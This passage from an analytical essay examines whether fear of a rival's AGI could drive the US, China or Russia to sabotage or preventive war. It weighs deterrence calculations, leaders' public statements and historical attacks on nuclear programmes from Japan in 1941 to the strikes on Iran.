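For example, suppose the trailing state has a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. If both sides wrecked each other's leading data centres and had to start again on equal terms, its chance would rise to 50 per cent. Retaliation in kind would have destroyed a programme that was probably going to lose anyway. The exchange is less attractive if the leader has enough data centres to absorb the damage, or if the trailing state makes good money from AI unrelated to the race.

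The leader would therefore have to threaten something the trailing state values more, such as its ports, its power grid or its armed forces. Mueller accepts that punishment would probably need to go beyond the attacker's AI sector, but he sees that such threats are harder to believe. A president who threatens to bomb a port in response to corrupted training data may not do it. If he does, he has deliberately widened the war to make his threats believable, even though nobody mistook the sabotage for a nuclear attack.

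Difficulty of attribution makes the problem worse, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Small operations are also often cheap, and Mueller notes that a state loses little by trying a cheap attack even if it will probably fail.

In the earlier example of striking a rival's project, a believer who put the chance of being dominated at 0.6 would accept a war risk of up to 22 per cent for a strike with an even chance of success. If nuclear deterrence raised the risk of war from an open missile strike to 40 per cent, he would not launch one.

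The same attacker might consider covert sabotage, which has only a 20 per cent chance of success but carries a 3 per cent risk of major war. At those odds of success he would accept up to a 7.6 per cent risk of war, so he would go ahead. A leader who put the chance of being dominated at 0.1 would not, because the expected gain would be less than the direct cost. To deter the believer, a major war would have to be more than three times as bad as being dominated, and the example made it only a quarter worse. Many leaders would surely consider a full nuclear exchange at least three times as bad. But a major war might stop short of a full exchange, and the attacker might persuade himself that it would.

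The risks also accumulate. If each operation carried a 3 per cent chance of major war, ten would carry a combined chance of about 26 per cent. Leaders who would have refused that risk at the start might take it on one operation at a time, especially if the first few drew no serious response.

Mueller argues, as a reason for optimism, that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Spoiling a training run might delay a rival by a few weeks. Leaders who only mildly preferred to slow the rival down could accept that and stop, but those who thought their country's survival depended on the result would have lost time without solving the problem. They would then have to choose between a much larger attack and living with the rival's AGI.

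## Whether leaders in Washington and Beijing think AGI would be decisive

A leader would have to believe three things before going to war over AGI: that it will arrive within a few years, that the first country to build it will keep its lead, and that this lead will threaten something vital to the leader's own country. People often hold one of these beliefs without the others. China's government calls AI enormously important, but that does not mean it thinks the country in second place will lose its independence. Many specialists doubt that leaders, especially in Beijing, hold all three beliefs.

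### The sceptics' case

Kyle Chan (2026), who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, asks in *Does China care about AGI?* why Washington and Beijing seem to view AGI differently. Both governments think AI is very important, and they see much the same stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space. But officials in Washington, including senior figures under President Biden, have thought about AGI much as an earlier generation thought about the atomic bomb, fearing that China would upset the balance of power by getting it first. Chan sees little sign of the same fear in Beijing.

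He thinks timing explains part of the difference. In early 2026 Microsoft's head of AI predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chinese technology leaders rarely give such short timelines. In an unusual public warning about jobs, a senior DeepSeek researcher spoke of the next 10 to 20 years. Chinese officials set dates for how widely firms should adopt AI, but not for the arrival of AI that rapidly improves itself.

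Many Chinese experts also expect to catch up. At a conference on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had recently hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that once somebody proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they have with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States but produced WeChat in China. If they are right, coming first matters much less than using the technology well. Chan, who remarks that nobody "won" the internet, sees the same attitude in AI Plus, Beijing's policy for spreading AI through industry and public services. AI Plus resembles the Internet Plus policy of 2015.

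Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They say most of China's influential policy advisers consider today's methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also doubt that China's top leaders want AGI as Americans usually define it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the people who talk most loudly about a race gain from it. American companies have cited the threat of Chinese AGI when asking for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted material. Analysts' interests are less obvious. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the collection by Kreps and colleagues, depends partly on gifts from philanthropists, some of whom have long worried about advanced AI. RAND says donors do not influence its findings,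 and the collection includes Fearon's argument that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence.

Companies that benefit from a claim can still be right about it, and their lobbying can work. If they persuade a president that China will dominate the world unless America builds AGI first, he will believe it whatever their motives.

### Following closely

The most important part of the sceptics' case is that leaders expect to catch up, because that expectation would remove the main reason to attack. As Mueller argues, a government that meant to copy a rival's AI would have no reason to bomb the laboratory it was copying from.

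Some evidence suggests that following closely works. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), one of DeepSeek's models nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, may have helped. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale with its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attempts. According to Brookings, distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

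But the strategy fails if the leader's advantage grows faster than the follower can copy. Delaney points out that even with the same models, China might lack the computing power to compete. In an intelligence recursion of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a country with more chips could pull away, and following closely would then fail at about the time when failure would be most frightening.

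Chinese confidence could also leave the government unprepared. Delaney notes that if influential people in China keep doubting language models and turn out to be wrong, American superintelligence might surprise them. Leaders who didn't see it coming would not start a war to prevent it, but those who realised late might have very little time to think.

### Racing is different from believing

Much of the sceptics' evidence shows that China isn't racing to build AGI, but a government can fear a rival's AGI without trying to build its own. A government that thought AGI was decisive and that it could not build it first would have more reason to consider force than one that expected to win. The advisers' doubts about language models and the general confidence in catching up matter more here, because they are evidence about beliefs.

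People who say China *is* racing face the same difficulty. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. One sign is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with money from the city and the science ministry. The foundation adds that success would close the gap with American firms and keep AGI models under the Party's control. Both would be good reasons to build AGI even if China's leaders thought it no more decisive than the internet.

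Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also describes a race. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* says that China's national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building AGI. Elsewhere, CSET reports that China is funding several approaches to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world. Several of China's leading scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. This partly supports both sides, because these scientists take AGI seriously but would have less reason to panic over an American language model.

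### What Americans in power have said

President Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake, as the Romanian news site Realitatea explained in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (2026). His use of "super intelligence" in speeches is therefore almost no evidence that he expects machines to become far cleverer than people. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

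Trump has said the main thing that matters in AI is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump plainly wants to win, but he does not say in any of these remarks what the loser would suffer.

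On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A president who thought the technology would decide who rules the world might want more control over it, but he might also fear that stricter rules would slow his own side down.

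American officials' views on AGI have differed between administrations. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe reports that the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips partly to secure a lead in AGI. They found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI and more interested in selling American technology to the world, though it still talked about China as if only one side could win. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told an audience in New York in November 2026 that the new talks with China should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His emphasis is close to that of people who think misreading is the main danger, but a treasury secretary would be expected to say something like this a week before a summit.

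In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "a significant first-mover advantage via the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His example was a cyberattack so good that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace. That would be a serious advantage, but the victim could still have its nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon quotes a version of the same phrase from Mitre and a co-author and argues that it gives little reason for extreme policies.

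Mitre's warning does not seem to have changed the discussion much. Just after a closed meeting with military cyber officials, Senator Mike Rounds responded to the broader threat by urging the Pentagon to work with fast-moving private companies. By November 2026, some members of Congress were worried instead about losing control of the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence for that reason.

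There is less evidence about serving military commanders. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security and found nobody who was confident about how AI would change relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee complained of a "visceral belief gap", meaning that officials had the information but didn't feel its force. The researchers work for OpenAI, which has an interest in officials taking AI more seriously, and the two interviewees they quote by name had left government service. Still, they did not report universal alarm, as that interest might have led them to.

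American company executives hold the strongest views, but they don't command armed forces. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" comes closest to describing decisive dominance. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November 2026 essay that people might lose control to systems a thousand times more capable than themselves, which is a different fear from losing to China.

### What China's leaders have said

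In 2018 Xi Jinping said AI would profoundly affect the economy, society and the international order, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China is racing to AGI. At a Politburo study session in 2025 he described AI as a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation, but he didn't mention AGI. In 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a public good and praised open-source models, which anybody can download and modify (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He was presenting a new international AI organisation with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Because the speech was meant to win friends abroad, he was unlikely to use it to announce a struggle for dominance.

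Xi told Trump at the White House in September 2026 that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi-language article *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen two months later, Xi said the two powers should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua.

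China has agreed to talk about AI risks but has avoided endorsing, at least in its own statement, a term that makes the technology sound superhuman. Before the September summit, Xinhua wrote about dialogues on "AI related issues" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026)). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, although Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

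Some Chinese planning documents mention AGI, but their meaning is disputed. The State Council's 2017 AI plan mentions it once in passing. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A follow-up article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, contrasted it with AI that can do only specific tasks. Both Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic conclude that the Politburo meant something fairly ordinary.

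The article gives them less support than they suggest. In the passage that Chan translates, the author says general AI is also known as "strong AI" and can draw inferences much as humans do, applying what it knows to new tasks. That is not far from some American definitions of AGI. But the passage doesn't include the idea of a decisive lead, and the author thought the technology was still in its early stages.

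The same ambiguous phrase appears in China's March 2026 Five-Year Plan. In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant pointed out that it took up less than half a sentence of the roughly 140-page document. Government spending after the 2023 Politburo meeting was also modest. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 advanced chips each, when American companies were assembling about 100,000 in one place.

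Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". But other officials and advisers sometimes use stronger language. Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from weak to strong and was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. The chairman of the Bank of China said that large models were shaping the global political order and were a pillar of national security, though he was announcing a programme to lend to and invest in the industry, so he had a reason to make it sound important.

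Chinese military views are the hardest to find. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. That would matter in a war but is an ordinary military ambition. The most suggestive evidence is research, cited by Patell and Guest, on Chinese military writers who saw AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. AlphaGo could only play Go, so their reaction doesn't show whether they think AGI would be decisive. But it suggests that Chinese officers might not accept an assurance that a private company's breakthrough had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control such a system, which would give them less reason to see it as an American advantage.

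Chinese company founders talk about AGI as freely as American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it "our destination", and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, expects AI to advance past AGI to superintelligence that improves itself. Wu makes a commercial case for AGI, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

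### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly on it. That is a plainer statement of decisive stakes than any of the remarks by Trump or Xi above. But he said it nine years ago, before modern language models, and saying it to schoolchildren committed him to little.

In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to Realitatea, it covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. Promising to preserve strategic stability is consistent with fearing for one's nuclear deterrent, but nuclear powers made such promises long before anyone worried about AGI. Russia's beliefs may matter most for preventive war, since Russia has little hope of winning the race or catching up by itself,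 but there is almost no recent evidence about what it believes.

### Comparing words with deeds

Leaders have reasons to hide or exaggerate what they think. An American official who wants a bigger budget has reason to overstate the Chinese threat. A Chinese leader who thought that AGI was decisive, and that China was behind, would have reason to play down AGI's importance so that Washington would relax and keep selling chips. The two governments' statements might therefore make American leaders sound more convinced that AGI would be decisive than they are, and Chinese leaders less convinced.

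Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence. Chan suggests watching whether Beijing imports as many advanced chips as it can, takes over private data centres, or stops companies from publishing their best models. A government that thought AGI would be decisive would probably do all three. One could ask the same questions about Washington.

| What a convinced government might do | United States | China |
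|---|---|---|
| Put chips first | Restricts exports to China, but has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 | Has limited its own imports of the H200 to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Control computing power | Private companies own most of it | Companies keep their data centres, but the state wants more say over where new ones go |
| Keep the best models secret | Most leading models are closed, but government policy supports open ones | Leading laboratories publish many of their models |
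| Pay for a crash programme | Commissions have called for one; four companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 | The Bank of China programme comes to about $28 billion a year, spread across the whole AI industry |

Neither government has behaved as if it were convinced that AGI would be decisive. Most of the American money is private, so it is evidence of what investors think, not what Washington thinks. Selling the H200 to China is especially hard to explain if Washington thinks the race will settle who dominates. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips, but governments restrict such sales for many ordinary military and commercial reasons.

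Another explanation for China's behaviour is that it lacks the resources to race. The Brookings analysis attributes China's focus on efficient models partly to American export controls and a shortage of money. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but left them scattered among small data centres, many of them underused. If the government had been desperate for AGI, it could have pooled them.

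The absence of a visible crash programme is some evidence that China's leaders do not consider AGI decisive, but it leaves a substantial chance that they do. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If China's leaders did consider AGI decisive, there might still be a 40 per cent chance of seeing no crash programme, because they lacked chips or were hiding it. If they didn't, the chance of seeing none might be 95 per cent. Seeing none should then lower the analyst's estimate that they consider AGI decisive from 50 to about 30 per cent.

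Chan thinks a secret programme is unlikely. He argues that if Beijing wanted to hide its interest in AGI, it would stop Chinese executives from talking about it in public and would not let state-run institutes put it in their names. This is a good argument against a hidden national effort, but it is weaker against the possibility that a small group of leaders has concluded that American AGI is dangerous, since they could do so without telling the institutes.

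The location and protection of data centres are harder to interpret. China is building many of them in its inland provinces, further from American forces in the Pacific, but the official purpose is to make better use of the country's scattered computing power. In the 2026 Five-Year Plan, Beijing also tells local governments to coordinate new computing infrastructure. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains this as an attempt to stop them from wasting money on data centres that nobody needs, but a leader preparing for an attack might issue the same order. Burying or heavily guarding sites would be much better evidence of such preparation, because it costs more and has few commercial benefits.

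Military plans would be even better evidence, but governments keep them secret and prepare for many wars they don't expect to fight. A leaked Chinese plan for attacking American data centres would show that somebody had thought about the problem, but not that Xi thought it was worth a war.

### Whether 2026 changed minds

AI improved very quickly in 2026, and official language changed with it. The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI at the White House and in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders were very concerned about "super intelligence" and favoured at least minimal safeguards, but they hadn't discussed what those would be.

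This is a real shift, mostly towards worry about accidents and loss of control. Leaders who feared that a rival would use AGI to dominate them might negotiate about the size of training runs or who owned the chips. What Trump and Xi agreed on would require little of either of them. It would suit governments that saw AI as dangerous but useful, and also governments that were privately much more frightened, because talking about incidents is a good way to learn about a rival.

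Some observers think Chinese views have changed more than the official language. After the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai released strong new models in 2026, an article in The Wire China argued that people wrongly infer from Beijing's emphasis on using AI for economic growth that China isn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. The new models are good evidence of what Chinese laboratories want and can do, but weaker evidence of what Xi thinks. They might even reassure him, since they suggest that following closely is working.

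One of Chan's signs may be starting to change. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors from the Asia Society in 2026 that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing their models, but there were public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits would be some evidence that Beijing thinks AGI would be decisive, but not conclusive evidence, because it already treats some ordinary industrial technologies as too valuable to share.

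### How fast beliefs could change

Chinese leaders have reacted quickly to past surprises in AI. The 2017 AI plan came about a year after AlphaGo's victory, and the Politburo took up general AI within months of ChatGPT's release. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, its founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks. A meeting is much easier to arrange than a national plan, but all of these responses show that news about AI reaches China's top leaders.

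The response each time was more cautious. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry was thinking on the scale of 1,024 chips. After DeepSeek's success, companies put its model into their apps and air conditioners. The government seems to have fitted each surprise into its existing economic policy, as the sceptics would expect.

That record may be a poor guide to a crisis. AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were impressive, but none of them threatened China's ability to defend itself. If an American AI system located a Chinese missile submarine, or American officials told the press that one could, the news would go to generals as well as economic planners, and the generals could act on it without believing in AGI.

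Undecided leaders, like the decision-makers Shanahan describes, could also change their minds quickly. They may simply adopt the view of whichever adviser they are talking to, whereas leaders who had carefully considered the question and decided that AGI is unlikely to be decisive would need strong evidence to change their view. In both capitals, some respectable advisers already think AI is the key to great-power competition.

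Delaney observes that attacking a rival's civilian AI projects with missiles would require a radical change in Chinese foreign and military policy, which might not happen in time. But he notes that accepted strategic thinking can change fast. Mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in the 1930s, and within a few decades it was the basis of American and Soviet security. His estimate that Chinese leaders are more likely than not to expect disempowerment is a forecast of what they will think as AI improves, so it is compatible with most of what the sceptics say about leaders' views today.

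Building AGI takes years of spending, and outsiders would probably notice if a government suddenly became serious about it. But an attack would mostly use missiles, hackers and agents that the government already has, so a leader who changed his mind during a crisis could act on the new belief long before it appeared in any budget or plan.

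## What states have done when they feared a lasting loss of power

In December 1941 Japan's leaders went to war with the United States, which they knew was much stronger. This is the closest historical case to the scenario in arguments about AGI, in which a leader sees a rival gaining a permanent lead and attacks while he still can. Most of the other evidence comes from governments that feared a rival's nuclear weapons programme. A few bombed the programme, but more considered an attack and decided against it.

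### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. The Japanese navy had fuel for about two years, or less if it had to fight. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan could never match. The United States would, in effect, end the embargo only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina.

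Japanese leaders thought that accepting these terms would end Japan's position as a great power, and that waiting would leave it too weak to refuse them. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without an operation but might be saved by a very dangerous one. Nagano and his colleagues expected early victories but would not promise to win a long war. They planned to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, seize the oil and rubber of South-East Asia, and hold on until the Americans grew tired and negotiated.

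The United States declared war the next day and fought until Japan surrendered in 1945, after two atomic bombs. Japan's leaders had judged the trend in power fairly accurately, but they misjudged the American response. The attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans unwilling to accept the compromise on which Japan's plan depended. In terms of Fearon's model of a declining state, Japan's leaders badly underestimated how much they would lose by fighting.

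Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 offers evidence for both sides of the argument about AGI. Its leaders knew they were starting a major war and were not reacting to a false alarm, which supports the view that fear of permanent decline can be enough to cause deliberate escalation. But they might have accepted a bad settlement if they had understood how the Americans would react. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1941, so they could also hope to keep something even if they lost. And they could work out from their oil stocks how quickly their position would decline, whereas a leader worried about AGI would be acting on a forecast.

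### The American debate over China's bomb

In the early 1960s some American officials feared that China would soon become the world's fifth nuclear power. According to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, President Kennedy was deeply concerned and seriously considered using force. The options included using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against Chinese nuclear facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest in acting against it.

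President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the following month. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint partly to the expected military costs. Officials had also revised their view of the stakes. State Department analysts had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, because using it would invite destruction by a far larger American one. They also thought bombing might miss some sites and would probably delay China's program by only a few years.

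The decision is weak evidence that leaders hold back when they believe they face a lasting loss of power, because most of the officials who made it no longer believed this. It is better evidence that alarm can fade when analysts ask exactly what a rival could do with a new weapon. Those analysts could draw on nineteen years of experience with nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has any experience with AGI.

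### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and more fighting followed along the border. China then had only a few nuclear weapons and poor means of delivering them. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann writes that Moscow seriously contemplated such a strike. Historians disagree about how much of the threat was a bluff to make Beijing negotiate.

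The Soviet threat may have been a bluff, but it got China to negotiate. In September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and the two sides agreed to resume border talks. China's leaders still feared an attack. They had people digging air-raid shelters, and in October most of the leaders left Beijing, partly because they suspected that Moscow would use the arrival of its negotiators as cover for a surprise attack. Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces on alert, apparently including the missile units.

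The Soviet Union never attacked. Its leaders do not seem to have feared that China was about to overtake them, so the episode is weak evidence about preventive war, but it is more useful for understanding how a threatened state behaves. The Soviet threat was deliberate and fairly specific, yet it left Chinese leaders expecting something much larger than a raid on a few nuclear sites. They responded with an alert that Moscow could have mistaken for preparations to launch. The deliberate threat had therefore created a risk of war through misreading, in addition to the risk of a deliberate Soviet attack.

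### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several nuclear bombs, and that "this country and this people would have been lost". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made the threat easier to believe. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors had access to it. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the raid was also an attack on the agency's safeguards.

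Iraq, already fighting Iran and with few means of hitting Israel, did not retaliate. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died in the raid, according to Fuhrmann. Fuhrmann thinks that past strikes delayed their targets' weapons programmes but notes that other scholars disagree about Osiraq. After the raid, Saddam put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. American bombers missed several of its sites during the 1991 Gulf War, partly because planners didn't know they existed.

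In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused. He wrote in his memoirs that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would "create severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders complained. The Israeli government did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which allowed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to act as if there had been no attack to avenge.

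Israeli leaders believed their country's survival was at stake when they attacked the Osiraq reactor in Iraq and the al Kibar reactor in Syria, and neither attack led to a wider war. In each case, though, Israel needed to destroy only one building, before it started working, in a country that could do little in return. The two attacks are good evidence that such beliefs lead to strikes when a strike looks easy and serious retaliation looks unlikely, but poor evidence about what leaders would do if the target could destroy their cities.

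An earlier attack on Osiraq shows how much an ongoing war can change a decision. Israel approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1977, but the Iranian government was not interested. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and days later Iranian aircraft bombed Osiraq on their way home from another raid, causing minor damage. The reactor had not become much more dangerous in three years, but Iran now had little to lose by attacking it. Delaney similarly remarks that American data centres would seem less outlandish targets during a war over Taiwan.

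### The attacks on Iran

In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he would never let his people live in the shadow of annihilation by an Iranian bomb. A few months earlier, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten the country's existence. In an article written before any attack, Good Authority, a political science website for general readers, linked such doubts to the fact that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly.

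By 2025, Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, were much weaker than before the missile exchanges of 2024, and Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and commanders. Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within months and that Israel's survival was at stake. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one. Israel's leaders may have disagreed, or thought they would not get another opportunity.

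Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel over the following days. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran replied by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and nobody died there. It carefully limited this attack because its leaders wanted to reply without provoking more American bombing. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. Iran also suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which left outsiders knowing less about its nuclear work.

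A second round of fighting came anyway. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with a barrage of drones and missiles against the Gulf states (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). The first round had ended within a fortnight, but this one still showed no sign of ending in mid-September, when *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) described its effects on cloud customers.

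The difference between Iran's two responses fits the idea that an attacked state widens a war when its leaders think their own survival is at stake. In June 2025 Iran lost facilities and commanders but kept its government, and responded narrowly. In 2026 its enemies killed its leader, and it attacked countries across the region. Iran's leaders may also have widened the war because they concluded that their earlier restraint had delayed the next attack by only eight months.

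Neither explanation involves Iran misreading the attack. Iran knew what Israel and the United States had hit, and both said openly why. But neither attacker used nuclear weapons, and Iran had none, so the war does not show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to such an attack.

### How often governments attack

Fuhrmann writes that states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and his survey, written shortly after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The first target was a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943, which set back production by a few months, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying what was left in 1944. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb, so the danger was much smaller than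 the Allies had feared.

Most of these attacks took place in wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq bombed the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iran's economy, and American aircraft hit many Iraqi sites in 1991. Good Authority counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. That count must leave out the American missiles fired at an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, presumably because the conflict with Saddam had never really ended. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 would be a third case if the two countries count as having been at peace after exchanging strikes in 2024.

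Governments have considered attacking far more often than they have attacked. Apart from the two cases already described, the table lists the main ones in Fuhrmann's survey in which a state that was not in a general war drew up plans to attack or asked for help, but did not strike.

| Who considered an attack | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel's Dimona reactor | Had plans, possibly with Soviet help, during the crisis before the Six-Day War |
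| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa's Y Plant | Asked the United States for help and got no encouragement |
| India, 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Indira Gandhi approved a strike, then called it off at the last minute |
| Pakistan, 1984 | Indian nuclear sites | Considered attacking during the same crisis |
| South Korea, 1991 | North Korea's Yongbyon site | Considered a raid |
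| United States, 1994 | North Korean nuclear sites | Signed a deal that froze the programme for a time |

With the American debate over China and the Soviet threat of 1969, that makes eight pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear programme but didn't, and two in which one attacked in peacetime. Israel's attack on Iran would be a third. The count is rough, because it treats India's several plans as one case and includes only plans that somebody later wrote about. Governments seldom publicise attacks they decided against, so the true share of cases in which states held back is probably higher.

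Some of those who held back had come close to fighting. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the North Korean programme dangerous and "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". His account plainly describes leaders knowingly accepting the risk of war over a rival's future weapon. They expected a war to be very destructive and took a deal when one became available. Perry wrote this years later, when sounding resolute could do him no harm, but the officials had drawn up real plans for military action.

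In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to explain the pattern statistically, using every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. They conclude that states are willing to accept substantial harm to themselves if they see a particular country's bomb as a serious threat to their security.

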